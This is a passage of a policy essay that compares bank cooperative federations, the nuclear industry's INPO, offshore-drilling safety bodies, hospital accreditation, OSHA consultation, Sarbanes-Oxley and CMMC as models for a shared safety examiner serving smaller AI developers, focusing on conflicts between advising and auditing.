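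The German federation Genoverband audits, advises, trains and lobbies for about 2,600 cooperatives, including more than 300 banks, according to *Der mächtige Genoverband und wie er weiter wachsen will*, an article on the federation's website. Its seven subsidiaries sell services such as bank consulting and energy advice. Banks also hire its communications experts during scandals, as a bank in Düsseldorf and Neuss did recently. German federations also advise banks on choosing board members, so a federation's auditors may later have to judge managers whom their colleagues recommended.

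Germany had 646 cooperative banks with 17.5 million members and assets of €1,240 billion at the end of 2025, down from 672 banks a year earlier, according to *Geschäftsentwicklung 2025* from BVR, their national association. BVR runs a fund that rescues member banks in trouble. Coelho and colleagues found that failures were rare or unknown in networks with such arrangements, which they attributed to early intervention and mergers between member banks.

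However, a low number of insolvencies can hide considerable trouble. Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Provinzbanken auf Abwegen* (2026) reported that five cooperative banks had needed rescue in two years, and that the group had covered about €1.3 billion of their risks. Roughly one bank in 270 therefore needed rescue each year, but none of the five counts as an insolvency. Mergers also make the record look better, because a weak bank that joins a strong one disappears from the statistics.

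### The bank that changed its auditor

The most expensive of these cases, the Volksbank Bad Salzungen Schmalkalden, raises an awkward question about the federations. The bank, in a small town in Thuringia, became known as the "Effenberg-Bank" after it hired the former footballer Stefan Effenberg as an adviser. It put money into brothels, an express laundry and holy water in Greece. BaFin, the federal financial regulator, temporarily took control of it. In 2025 the other cooperative banks rescued it with more than €500 million, and the managers and supervisory board lost their posts.

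The bank had left Genoverband roughly a decade earlier for another auditing body, PDG in Erfurt. PDG examined the bank's annual accounts, found them in order and later faced criticism for it. This description comes from the website of Genoverband, a competitor of PDG, and a reckless bank can still keep accurate accounts. The case proves that a member could change its auditor despite compulsory membership, much as members could in 1910, when the Bavarian association complained about its rivals. It doesn't prove that advisory work made PDG lenient, or that Genoverband would have stopped the managers.

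A larger bank, the Volksbank Braunschweig Wolfsburg, soon ran into difficulty as well. It owned stakes in property, gyms and restaurants, and in March 2026 it still had no audited group accounts for 2024. The bank said the only reason was that it had to include a former investment retrospectively. By July it had called on the rescue fund and parted with its chief executive, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Reaktion auf Finanzskandale* (2026).

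The cooperative banks responded by voting to widen the fund's rights to intervene at individual banks, according to BVR's *Geno Next Level* (2026). They did not separate advice from auditing. In Börsen-Zeitung's interview *Genoverband hält am Ausbau der Bankberatung fest*, the federation defended its plans to expand bank consulting and said the lesson for its audits was to check whether a fault found at one bank could also occur at others.

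### Québec and Finland: central bodies with more power

Federations in Québec and Finland can do more than advise and audit. *Financial Cooperative Umbrella Organisation* (Torres, 2025) describes their powers, and the table compares them with those of the German system.

| | Germany | Québec | Finland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member banks | 646 (2025) | 208 in the Desjardins Group (2022) | 147 in three groups (2023) |
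| Examiner | Regional auditing federations | The federation's Monitoring Office | Each group's central institution |
| Power over a weak member | Rescue fund can intervene | Federation can take over as administrator | Central institution can issue instructions |
| Who bears the cost of a rescue | A national fund for cooperative banks | A group fund that can charge all members | The central institution and its member banks |

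The Desjardins federation sets standards for its member banks, called *caisses*, and runs educational programmes. It also inspects the caisses and must report the results to the Autorité des marchés financiers, Quebec's financial regulator. A caisse can leave the group only by dissolving itself, so it can't resign to avoid a harsh inspector. If a caisse gets into trouble, the group's security fund can order it to merge and can divide the cost among the other caisses.

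In Finland, each central institution supervises its member banks, instructs them on risk management and internal controls, and may supply other services. The law requires it to support a member bank that might otherwise go into liquidation. The central institution and its members are liable for one another's debts, so the deposit insurer treats each group as a single bank.

Suppose a bank with €5 million of capital can make a loan that has a 90% chance of earning €1 million and a 10% chance of losing €20 million. The bank can't lose more than its capital, so it gains €400,000 on average. If the loan fails, the other banks must cover the remaining €15 million. This costs them €1.5 million on average, so they have good reason to pay an examiner who will stop the loan. Without shared liability, that cost would fall on the depositors, few of whom could assess the bank's lending.

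The incentive to audit carefully is strongest when the auditor's own organisation has to pay for rescues, as in Finland. In Germany, the regional federations audit the banks, but a national fund pays for rescues. A federation that passes a bad bank harms its own members, but banks across the country share the cost.

### When a public supervisor relies on a federation

A public supervisor would struggle to inspect hundreds of small banks closely every year. Under *auxiliary supervision*, a federation collects data, examines the banks and recommends action, but only the public supervisor can enforce those recommendations. Under *delegated supervision*, the federation can also make a bank correct its faults. Coelho and colleagues take this distinction from a 2006 World Bank study by Carlos Cuevas and Klaus Fischer.

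BaFin uses the German federations' audit reports when it assesses each bank. BaFin and the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, also ask the federations to cover particular subjects in their audits. In Brazil, regional cooperatives supervise the local ones and may inspect them on the central bank's instructions. The central bodies of French cooperative banks can also issue orders and impose penalties. Brazil sets a lower minimum capital requirement for cooperatives that belong to a network, at 12% of risk-weighted assets compared with 17% for those that don't.

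A supervisor that relies on these reports needs a way to check them. It could re-examine a random 32 of Germany's 646 cooperative banks each year. If the federations had missed or hidden serious faults at 10% of the banks, the sample would have about a 97% chance of including at least one such bank. At 2%, the chance would be just under half. The second examiner would also have to recognise the fault. An AI regulator could check a combined body's reports the same way, by testing a random sample of the models it had passed.

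Repeat examinations matter more because a federation has its own conflicts of interest. The banks it examines usually elect its board. The banks' managers are often also customers, and may make decisions that suit themselves. Cuevas and Fischer considered this one of the main causes of failure among cooperative banks. Ordinary members rarely intervene, because when they leave they typically get back only what they paid for their shares, however well the bank has done. Coelho and colleagues note that some members don't realise they own the bank. The federation's auditors partly make up for members' lack of oversight, but that lack of oversight also means few people outside the federation would notice if the auditors did their job badly.

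### How much carries over to AI

Liability for one another's mistakes would be the hardest part of this system for AI developers to copy. Suppose 200 developers each paid $25,000 a year into a common fund. A single $50 million claim would use up ten years of contributions. Many members might also have built on the same open model, so one flaw could produce dozens of claims at once. It would be more realistic for the fund to cover only the first $2 million of any claim. Each payout would then cost a member no more than $10,000, which might be enough to make members care about one another's safety work. Nuclear operators face a related pressure through their insurance.

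Even a modest fund could make an AI examiner less open. When a cooperative bank runs out of money, the other banks must step in regardless of what the auditors have published. But someone harmed by an AI system usually has to prove that the system was at fault, and an honest audit report might provide the proof. The body would then have a financial reason to keep the report secret while making the developer fix the flaw.

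Small AI developers may also compete with each other more than local banks do. Local banks have seldom competed, which makes it easier for them to share staff and information, although online banking is eroding this advantage. Two start-ups that sell legal chatbots may pursue the same law firms from the start, and neither will want a rival on the board to see its inspection reports. A shared body could withhold these reports from board members, or it could recruit developers that have little to fear from each other because they work in different fields, such as software for schools and software for hospitals.

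Bank losses are also easier to measure than the harm AI models do. The auditor in Maulburg could say how much was missing, and a second auditor could have checked the figure. An AI examiner can count how often a model leaks private data in a test, but can't put a reliable figure on the harm the model will do once people use it. Future bank losses can be hard to measure too, though, because a risky loan can appear sound until the borrower stops paying. BVR's president, Marija Kolak, said that the effects of mismanagement at member banks mostly appeared years later.

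A shared name should be easier to reproduce. If customers came to trust a safety certificate, a scandal at one certified developer would damage all the others. That pressure would weaken if members could easily switch certificates, as the bank in Thuringia switched auditors.

Members also need a reason to stay when an examination goes badly. A caisse can leave its federation only by dissolving, and a German cooperative must belong to some federation. An AI developer could resign after a harsh draft report, unless the law or its customers required membership. A regulator could offer lighter rules to members, as Brazil does, but some developers would then join mainly for that benefit.

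A public regulator, BaFin, also backs the federations, and it could take control of the bank in Thuringia when its managers went too far. An AI body without such a regulator could expel a dangerous developer, but the developer could keep selling its model.

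## Nuclear power: an industry body that evaluates and assists

American nuclear power companies share a private body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), that grades each of their plants and helps the weak ones improve. They founded it in December 1979, after part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission had just told the industry to police its own standards of excellence under a strict public regulator. Unlike that regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), INPO can't close a plant. It also keeps its grades confidential, but its criticism has helped force out top executives.

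### How INPO combines support and examination

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) describes its work in a chapter of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). Every company with a licence to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs to INPO, and their chief executives dominate its board. The 22 members pay most of its $110 million yearly budget, or about $5 million each on average. About 70 of its 375 staff are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months.

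Besides evaluating plants, INPO accredits their training, spreads lessons from incidents and sends teams to help with particular problems. For example, a plant that struggles with a type of maintenance may get a visit from an engineer whose own plant does it well. Members must report incidents, the most urgent within six working days. INPO analyses the reports and can issue recommendations that bind every member. Its evaluators later check whether each plant has followed them.

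Each activity can inform the others. In 2016 INPO noticed that control-room operators were making basic errors more often. Over the next two years it made more than 20 visits to watch operators at work and in training, and issued binding recommendations. By INPO's own account, operators' performance improved and the improvement lasted.

### One evaluation, from visit to grade

*Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the 2011 report by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, gives the fullest public description of how INPO evaluations worked around 2010. The commission studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry.

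An INPO evaluation team had about 20 people. One third were permanent INPO evaluators, one third were on long-term loan, and the rest were peers who joined for that visit only and could not work for the company under evaluation. The team spent two weeks studying data from the plant, two weeks on site, a week writing its report, and perhaps another week reviewing it with INPO's president. On site, it examined operations, maintenance and engineering, and watched operators handle simulated emergencies. INPO avoided checklists because it did not want plants to aim merely to tick boxes.

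INPO graded each plant from 1 (best) to 5. About 40% received a 1, 40–50% a 2, and 10–15% a 3 or 4, which would be roughly seven to ten of the 66 sites. INPO had last given a 5 in the late 1980s. Each plant had to write down how it would fix each problem. INPO shared useful lessons with other members without naming the plant.

INPO has since made evaluations more flexible. *New INPO evaluation process pilots at Prairie Island* (USA Communications, 2019) describes a pilot at that plant in which the full team spent a week on site and a week writing before a smaller team returned to check the findings. Plants now host an evaluation about every two years, alternating between two types. One type follows the rules of the World Association of Nuclear Operators, and INPO usually sends 18 to 25 people. The other starts with a core team of four, and INPO adds people if it has concerns about the plant's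 performance. The evaluators still give a grade from 1 to 5 and present their results to the company's chief executive.

A weak plant gets closer monitoring and, if necessary, a recovery plan with help from INPO and other companies. If its owner does not respond, INPO's chief executive can take the matter to the owner's chief executive and then to its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership.

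### Little separation between helpers and evaluators

INPO barely separates the people who help a plant from those who evaluate it. Each of its "continuum leaders" monitors about six plants. When a plant starts to decline, the leader works with its managers on a recovery plan and later sits on the core team that evaluates it, so the leader may have to judge whether their own advice worked. INPO distinguishes between enforcing standards and collaborating with members, but one person can do both. An older INPO document, *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, describes technical divisions organised around programmes that included evaluation and assistance, so the two roles may once have been more separate.

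Visiting peers reduce the risk of self-review, especially on the larger teams. But INPO runs the world association's Atlanta centre, so the larger evaluations don't involve a separate examining organisation.

Roles are more clearly divided in training. INPO staff evaluate training programmes and help improve them, but an independent National Nuclear Accrediting Board decides whether to accredit them, and can put a programme on probation or withdraw its accreditation. According to Entergy's *Credibility, Competency, Teamwork at the Core of Nuclear Training Programs’ Accreditation*, the NRC endorsed the scheme in 1985, and plants can use accreditation to meet federal training rules.

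### Why companies care about a confidential grade

Once a year, INPO's president meets privately with the chief executives and tells them the grade of every site. In the commission's account, an executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1. The other companies have good reason to press a weak company, and sometimes to lend it staff, because one accident could turn the public against all of them. They also have a financial reason, because federal law makes every operator pay extra premiums after a major accident at another's plant, as Reddy notes in a blog post on AI liability.

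Grades also affect insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an industry-owned insurer that covers damage at the plants, receives INPO's evaluation reports and charges less for plants with good grades. A company that left INPO would have to show NEIL that it had equivalent oversight, and the commission thought NEIL might well withdraw cover.

The third source of pressure is the NRC. If INPO learns that a company has broken federal rules and not reported it, INPO must make sure the NRC finds out. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes the industry as an unusually effective case of self-regulation, but stresses that the NRC can still revoke licences. It also cites the argument that self-regulation survives partly because companies fear stricter public regulation.

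### Peach Bottom

The best-known example of INPO's power is the case of the Philadelphia Electric Company's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, which Joseph Rees described in his history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). In the commission's similar account, INPO's concerns prompted the NRC to close the plant, and INPO's criticism then helped to force out the company's leaders.

INPO's president, Zack Pate, gave a more detailed history in a letter to a committee of the company's board. Austin (1988) forwarded the letter to the NRC on the company's behalf.

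| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1984 | INPO finds that performance is declining and warns the company's leaders |
| December 1985 | INPO returns early and gives the plant a 5 |
| October 1986 | INPO finds some improvement and raises the grade to 4 |
| March 1987 | The NRC orders a shutdown after reports that operators slept on shift |
| September 1987 | INPO gives the plant another 5 |
| October–November 1987 | INPO assistance teams find serious problems in management and maintenance |
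| January 1988 | INPO asks the company to show its criticism to the NRC, NEIL and the plant's co-owners |

The letter makes INPO look less powerful than the usual story does. More than two years of private warnings, including the worst possible grade, did not close the plant or change how the company ran it. The plant shut down after General Electric engineers, whom the company had hired to make the operators more professional, reported the operators to the NRC. The engineers had already told the company's managers, without success.

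Confidentiality did not make the company candid either. INPO saw the company's internal interviews only in December 1987, after a long argument. Witnesses alleged that everyone in the control room had once been asleep and that operators had played video games there. Pate wrote that the situation had been worse than the managers had told INPO.

INPO had more influence once the company needed the NRC's permission to restart. At the company's request, INPO had formed a panel of industry experts, which told the company's leaders that they were failing to accept responsibility. In his letter, Pate called the operators' behaviour an embarrassment to the nation and doubted that the same managers could change the company. Austin, the company's president, resigned five days after forwarding the letter. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes INPO as having leaked damaging information to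 the NRC, but in the letter INPO openly asked the company to hand it over.

Pate also used the findings of the two assistance visits as evidence against the managers. Adams and Ferreira's model predicts this danger, because a company that accepts help may be providing evidence for a later complaint. Other chief executives could have responded by fixing their problems sooner or by showing INPO less. Since the evaluations are secret, outsiders can't tell which reaction was more common.

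### The performance record

American nuclear plants have become much more reliable since INPO began. The median capability factor, the share of its maximum output a plant is able to produce, is above 93%. The commission reported that "collective radiation accident rates" had fallen to a sixth of their 1980s level and that emergency shutdowns had become much rarer. However, emergency shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two years of record lows, and INPO acknowledges that the industry is struggling to meet its target of halving consequential failures from the 2021 level.

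It is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. Every nuclear operator joined, so there are no non-members to compare, as King and Lenox had when they studied the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. The government also reformed its own safety regulation after Three Mile Island. Later, deregulation exposed some plants to competition, which gave their owners another reason to keep them running. The number of reactors has also fallen, from 104 in about 2010 to around 95. If the weakest were the ones that closed, the average would have risen without any plant improving.

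*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's effects in 1998 and found that its work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. This is useful evidence on reliability, but it depends on how well the researchers separated INPO's influence from everything else that changed.

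Reliability is also only a rough guide to the risk of disaster. American reactors have run for very roughly 4,000 reactor-years since 1979 without another meltdown on the scale of Three Mile Island. If such accidents happened once every 4,000 reactor-years on average, the chance of seeing none in that time would still be about 37%.

### Secrecy and closeness to the industry

INPO's critics object that the companies it evaluates also fund it. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has asked whether this compromises INPO's impartiality, and has sometimes faulted both INPO and the NRC for inspecting plants with too little scepticism. Evaluators on loan also know they will return to companies that INPO grades. Because the grades are secret, outsiders can't check whether INPO is lenient.

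INPO replies that plant staff speak frankly only if they trust INPO to keep their comments private and use them constructively. An advisory council of 10 to 15 people from outside the industry reviews INPO's work, and NRC staff can watch some evaluations if the company agrees. INPO's close ties to the industry also give it expertise, since it matches industry salaries and can borrow people whom a public agency could not afford. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". This suggests INPO is thorough, but it could still soften its grades.

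These replies are most convincing when a public regulator makes its own checks, and the NRC may soon make fewer. In *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown*, Nilsen (2026) reported a proposal to cut the NRC's inspection hours by 40%. Officials said the affected inspections found few problems because companies had good practices, and that the inspectors based at each plant would stay. However, one NRC employee told Nilsen inspectors had made significant safety findings that the plants had missed. Allison MacFarlane, a former NRC chair, pointed to Fukushima in Japan, where regulators had effectively let the operator police itself before the 2011 disaster.

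Nieh has defended fewer inspections by citing the industry's strong safety culture, which INPO helped to build. If the NRC withdraws because INPO seems to work well, it could weaken the government power that made companies listen to INPO.

### The oil industry's version

In 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and causing a huge oil spill. The national commission on the disaster wanted the oil industry to create a safety body like INPO, but warned against copying it exactly. Nuclear plants stand on fixed sites and use a few known designs, while oil companies keep moving to new places and may not want inspectors from rival firms to see their technology.

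The commission insisted that the new body be independent of the American Petroleum Institute (API), which sets standards for the industry but also lobbies for it and had often opposed stricter safety rules. The commission did not think the public would trust a safety body controlled by a lobby. Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* reports that API objected to the commission's wider criticism of the industry, saying that one incident should not cast doubt on every company and that API was already developing its own deepwater safety programme.

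The US Chemical Safety Board's *Board Action Report Notation Item 2025 56* records that API later founded the Center for Offshore Safety itself. American Petroleum Institute (2020) dates the Center to 2011. The Center publishes guidance, shares lessons from incidents and authorises outside firms to audit companies' safety management systems. Its auditors are therefore more separate from its advisers than INPO's are, but a lobby group founded the Center, whereas INPO avoids promoting nuclear power to protect its credibility.

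The Center also began with weaker ties to its regulator. *Offshore safety in the wake of the Macondo disaster* (Weaver, 2014) found no formal link between the Center's audit system and the federal agency. According to the National Academies, the agency later required accredited, independent auditors for every audit under its rules.

Breaking Energy's *Making offshore operations even safer* (2015) says the Center's members reported no deaths, no loss of well control and no spill of 10,000 gallons or more in the Gulf for 2013. One good year shows little about rare disasters, since BP, which operated the Deepwater Horizon well, reportedly had an excellent drilling record in the Gulf before the explosion. Bud's Offshore Energy, a specialist blog, credits the Center with strengthening companies' safety management but says that incomplete voluntary data limit the value of its performance reports.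 The National Academies list the Center alongside a new regulator, compulsory safety management and new rules for well control, so its effect is as hard to isolate as INPO's.

### What smaller AI developers lack

Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, draw eight lessons for AI, four from aviation and four from nuclear power. They argue that voluntary initiatives can play an important part in governing frontier AI because they use the companies' own expertise and resources. They make five recommendations to industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum and two to national regulators. Their argument concerns the largest developers, and smaller ones lack much of what INPO depends on.

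| What INPO depends on | Nuclear operators | Smaller AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Money | About $5 million a year from each member | 200 members paying $25,000 each would raise $5 million in total |
| Visiting peers | About 30 a year from each member | A ten-person company could hardly spare one |
| Shared reputation | One accident can threaten every plant | Customers may blame only the product that failed |
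| Savings for members | An avoided emergency shutdown saves about $10 million, by INPO's estimate | Much of the benefit of a safer model goes to other people |
| Insurance | The industry's insurer expects membership | Many developers can operate without comparable cover |
| Public power | The NRC can close a plant | Developers usually need no licence to release a model |

Some of these gaps may be smaller than they look. An AI examiner can test a copy of a model without sending 20 people to a remote site, so each evaluation should need less money and fewer peers. Companies can also become more cohesive. According to Rees, officials remembered the nuclear companies before Three Mile Island as isolated "baronies", and the accident brought them together.

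New nuclear companies are a closer parallel to smaller AI developers. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a government pilot programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Most have never built a reactor, so they have not seen INPO save anyone money, and some may regard it as more red tape. The figure may exaggerate their reluctance, since one other company hoped to join and three more had not ruled it out. An adviser to one of those three, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit fully to INPO's framework because the company did not know how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors.

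## Sectors that keep advice and examination apart

At INPO, one person can coach a nuclear plant and then help grade it. Other sectors restrict combining these roles, some much more than others. American hospitals can buy advice from an affiliate of the body that accredits them, while an international standard bars certification bodies from selling such advice to anyone. The rules for workplace safety, company accounts and defence suppliers fall in between.

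### Hospitals: an accreditor with a consulting affiliate

A hospital must meet federal health and safety conditions before Medicare, the US public insurance programme for elderly and disabled people, will pay it. State inspectors or an approved private accreditor can check whether it meets them. The best-known accreditor is the Joint Commission, a non-profit that accredited about 4,300 hospitals in 2005.

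In 1986 the Joint Commission created an affiliate, now called Joint Commission Resources, which sells hospitals advice on how to meet the Joint Commission's standards. A year later the two organisations set up a firewall. GAO's *Hospital Accreditation* (2006), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, describes its main rules at that time:

- The consultants had separate offices, telephones and computers from the Joint Commission.
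- They could not tell the Joint Commission which hospitals were clients, and its inspectors (called surveyors) could not ask.
- A consultant had to leave a hospital immediately if surveyors arrived.
- Surveyors could not survey a hospital they had advised in the previous three years, and consultants could not advise one they had surveyed in that time.
- Nobody could suggest that buying advice would help a hospital to win accreditation.

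The firewall separated information but not money or control. The Joint Commission appointed the affiliate's directors and chief executive, could dismiss them, approved the affiliate's budget, and received its surplus cash each year. A surveyor who doesn't know which hospitals are clients can't favour them, but the Joint Commission's leaders still gain if the consulting sells well.

GAO found no sign of serious breaches, but its evidence was limited. None of the 25 staff members it interviewed knew of a colleague who had linked consulting to accreditation, but GAO pointed out that such interviews could not show whether anyone had broken the rules. Six hospitals that had bought advice gave similar answers, but GAO had invited about 80, and any with something to hide had little reason to reply.

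The Joint Commission's legal department also never carried out the annual firewall audits required by the organisation's 2004 and 2005 policies. Senior staff said the department was not equipped for the job. In 2005 an outside firm carried out the first external review and found only minor faults, such as a shared computer folder that some of the affiliate's publishing staff could open. The firm did not certify that the firewall protected accreditation, because there was no standard for judging firewalls. GAO advised both organisations to keep monitoring the firewall but did not call for them to separate. According to The Joint Commission's *Firewall Policy Summary*, the policy is now audited every year.

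A shared AI body would find some of these rules hard to copy. The Joint Commission had over 900 staff and its affiliate about 180, so each could employ its own experts. An AI body with only one specialist in biological misuse would have to assign her to one side of the firewall, leaving the other with no expert in that field.

### The 2026 rule on consulting by accreditors

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) became concerned after the Wall Street Journal reported in 2017 on the Joint Commission's conflicts of interest. The newspaper also found that 20 of the Commission's 32 board members were executives at health systems it accredited or at their parent organisations. CMS asked for public comments in 2018 and received about 128, which split roughly in half. Most accreditors and the facilities that bought their advice saw no conflict, while individuals, patient advocates, provider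 associations and one accreditor did. The Joint Commission (2019) argued that safer care considerably outweighed what it called a "small, residual perception of potential risk".

CMS proposed restrictions in February 2024 and published the final version on 16 June 2026, in CMS's *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs)* (2026). From 16 June 2027, an accreditor may not sell consulting to a facility whose Medicare status depends on its accreditation:

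- before the facility's first survey;
- in the 12 months before each later survey;
- in response to a complaint that the accreditor has received about the facility.

Most facilities have a survey every 36 months, so the accreditor can still sell them advice during the first 24 months. In its announcement, CMS (2026) singled out mock surveys, in which consultants rehearse the real inspection with the hospital's staff. General education is still allowed, and facilities can hire an independent consultant or a different accreditor at any time.

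CMS worried that an accreditor that also consults for hospitals might overlook a client's faults to make its advice seem effective, or exaggerate the faults of other hospitals to win their business. Several commenters replied that a good firewall prevents this, because surveyors never learn what the consultants did. CMS answered that the conflict might still influence the decision to accredit a hospital, even if the surveyors were honest. It therefore decided that firewalls were not enough, though it will still require them.

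The new rule and the Joint Commission's own policy restrict nearly opposite things. The policy lets the affiliate prepare a hospital for a survey, but bars it from disputing the survey's findings or helping the hospital to fix them. CMS restricts the preparation because it wants to stop accreditors from coaching hospitals to pass. It considers the months after a survey the best time for advice, because the findings are fresh and the hospital has time to make lasting changes. If the affiliate keeps its policy after June 2027, it will have much less to sell to the hospitals that the Joint Commission accredits.

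The timing rule also slightly weakens the firewall, because consultants must know which facilities their colleagues accredit and when the next surveys are due. One commenter objected that this would require a constant flow of information from the accreditation side, and CMS agreed. Surveyors are supposed to arrive unannounced, though a due date reveals less than the actual day of a visit.

CMS did not expect the rule to cost facilities much. Only four of the nine approved accreditors sell consulting, and the other five provide education free. Independent consultants are an imperfect substitute because, as CMS acknowledged, they may not have access to an accreditor's own standards. One commenter said small facilities could not afford the accreditors' consulting anyway. CMS replied that it had seen no evidence that larger facilities with consultants consistently did better on surveys than smaller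 ones without. If that is right, small facilities lose little under the rule. The reply also means CMS had no clear sign that accreditors favoured their clients.

The evidence that accreditors miss serious problems is stronger than the evidence that consulting is the cause. State inspectors survey some accredited facilities again as a check. In the 2019 fiscal year, 42% of these checks at hospitals, 34% at outpatient surgery centres and 8% at home health agencies found at least one serious deficiency that the accreditor had missed, according to the proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024). An earlier GAO investigation, cited by the Senate Finance Committee (2006), concluded that the Joint Commission's old survey process failed to identify three quarters of the hospitals where states found serious deficiencies.

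These figures combine accreditors that sell consulting with accreditors that don't, and a hospital can change between two surveys. Comparing an accreditor's consulting clients with the other hospitals it accredits would be more useful. CMS proposed that accreditors report to it twice a year whom they had advised and when, which would provide most of the data for this comparison.

### Workplace safety: free advice with a limit on secrecy

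The owner of a small factory who suspects its machines are dangerous may be afraid to ask the regulator for advice, because an inspector who sees the machines can fine the business. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) dealt with this problem by funding a separate advisory service, the *On-Site Consultation Program*, which has offered small and medium-sized businesses free, confidential visits since 1975. A state agency or state university runs the service in each state, mostly with federal money. Its consultants look for hazards, take air and noise samples, train workers and help the employer set up a safety programme.

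The consultants can't issue fines, and federal regulations generally prevent them from giving the employer's name or their findings to inspectors. In return, the employer must agree to correct every serious hazard by a set date and to post a list of them where workers can see it. If a hazard could kill or badly injure someone at any moment, the employer must get workers away from it immediately. The service must notify the inspectors if the employer fails to do this, or misses the deadline for correcting a serious hazard without getting an extension.

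This arrangement largely solves the problem in Adams and Ferreira's model, where people hide information from an adviser who can take control away from them. An employer who is willing to fix a hazard can disclose it with little risk, because only a refusal to act leads to a referral. A similar rule for AI might give a start-up 30 days to stop its chatbot from leaking patient records, and involve a regulator only if the leak continued. Immediate dangers would need a much shorter deadline. But the service is voluntary, so an employer who does not intend to fix anything will not call.

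A small part of the programme also combines advice and examination. A business that has had a full consultation, corrected its hazards, kept its injury rate low and built a good safety programme can join the Safety and Health Achievement Recognition Program (SHARP). OSHA then removes the site from its list of routine inspections, usually for up to two years at first and up to three after a renewal. Inspectors can still come after a death or a formal complaint. The service that helped the business also assesses whether it qualifies, so the service is partly reviewing its own work. In years without a visit, businesses assess themselves and send the results to the service for review, according to OSHA (2025). More than 1,000 sites belong to SHARP.

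The service now makes about 20,000 visits a year. This is probably a decline, since the U.S. Department of Labor gives an average of nearly 24,000 a year over the last decade. Of those visits, 98% were to worksites with 250 or fewer employees. The visits are free, but the employer has to provide staff time and pay for the repairs. For a small business, this is the most generous arrangement described here, but it depends on continued taxpayer funding.

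These numbers show that small businesses will ask for help when it is free and separate from enforcement, but they don't measure how many injuries the help prevents. SHARP sites must have low injury rates to join, so comparing them with other businesses would mostly reflect how OSHA selected them. The Ontario trial, which offered free advice to randomly chosen manufacturers, found no clear effect on injury claims.

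### Company accounts: the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing its accounts and about $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding large debts, and Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. The Act prevents an accounting firm from selling certain services to a listed company while it audits that company:

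- bookkeeping;
- designing or installing financial computer systems;
- valuations and fairness opinions;
- actuarial work;
- running the company's internal audit;
- management or human resources work;
- broking, investment advice or investment banking;
- legal services and expert services unrelated to the audit.

A new regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, can add services to the list. The Securities and Exchange Commission wrote the detailed rules and based them on three principles: an auditor should not act as management, audit its own work or argue the client's case. Most of the listed services violate at least one of these principles.

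The Act still allows auditors to sell other services, including most tax advice, if the company's audit committee approves them in advance. The committee is made up of independent directors, so managers who might want a friendly auditor can't buy these services on their own. Auditors can also describe the weaknesses they find and recommend improvements. Congress therefore stopped well short of a complete ban on advice, which left part of the financial incentive in place.

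The Act is hardest on small listed companies. A company with three people in its finance department might once have asked its auditor to help with the books. It now has to do the work itself or pay a second firm, which must first learn the business. Private companies mostly fall outside these rules. Congress also told state regulators not to presume that the same standards suit small and medium-sized accounting firms that don't audit listed companies.

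The statistical evidence on auditors selling non-audit services to the companies they audit is mixed. Causholli and colleagues found that the prospect of selling these services was associated with worse accounts, but only before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act banned many of them. The Act also required audit partners to rotate, created inspections of audit firms and made chief executives certify their companies' accounts, so the ban may not be the only reason for the change.

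The Act also influenced organizations outside accounting. Although most of it does not apply to non-profits, the Joint Commission reviewed its relationship with its consulting affiliate after the Act passed, and much of the firewall that GAO examined dates from that review.

### Defence suppliers: different firms for advice and assessment

Tens of thousands of companies make parts or write software for the US military, and many hold technical drawings that foreign hackers would like to steal. For years the Defense Department mostly let these companies declare that they met its security requirements. In 2019 its inspector general examined a group of contractors and found that they did not consistently meet the requirements. The Department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which it began to write into contracts in November 2025.

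Under the US Defense Department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a supplier at the middle of three levels must meet 110 requirements on matters such as passwords, encryption and incident response. For some contracts the supplier can assess itself, but for others an authorised private firm must assess it every three years. To prevent assessors from reviewing their own work, a firm or individual that has helped a supplier prepare for CMMC can't take part in that supplier's assessment for three years.

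The firms can still advise some suppliers and assess others, which keeps more experts available. But two firms could regularly assess each other's advisory clients, each knowing that a harsh report might bring one in return. People enforcing the rule would not notice this unless they looked for the pattern. A shared AI body that sent its members to a friendly outside examiner could have the same problem.

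Small suppliers pay heavily for outside assessment. The Defense Department estimated that a small company would spend about $105,000 over three years on a middle-level certification assessment and the related paperwork, not counting the security measures. Separating advice from assessment adds to a supplier's expenses because it must pay both an adviser and an assessor to learn its network, though much of the $105,000 would remain if one firm could do both jobs.

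CMMC is too new for anyone to know whether its certificates are reliable, let alone how much separating advice from assessment contributes. The inspector general's findings support outside assessment over self-assessment, but they don't show that an outside assessor who had also advised the supplier would do a bad job.

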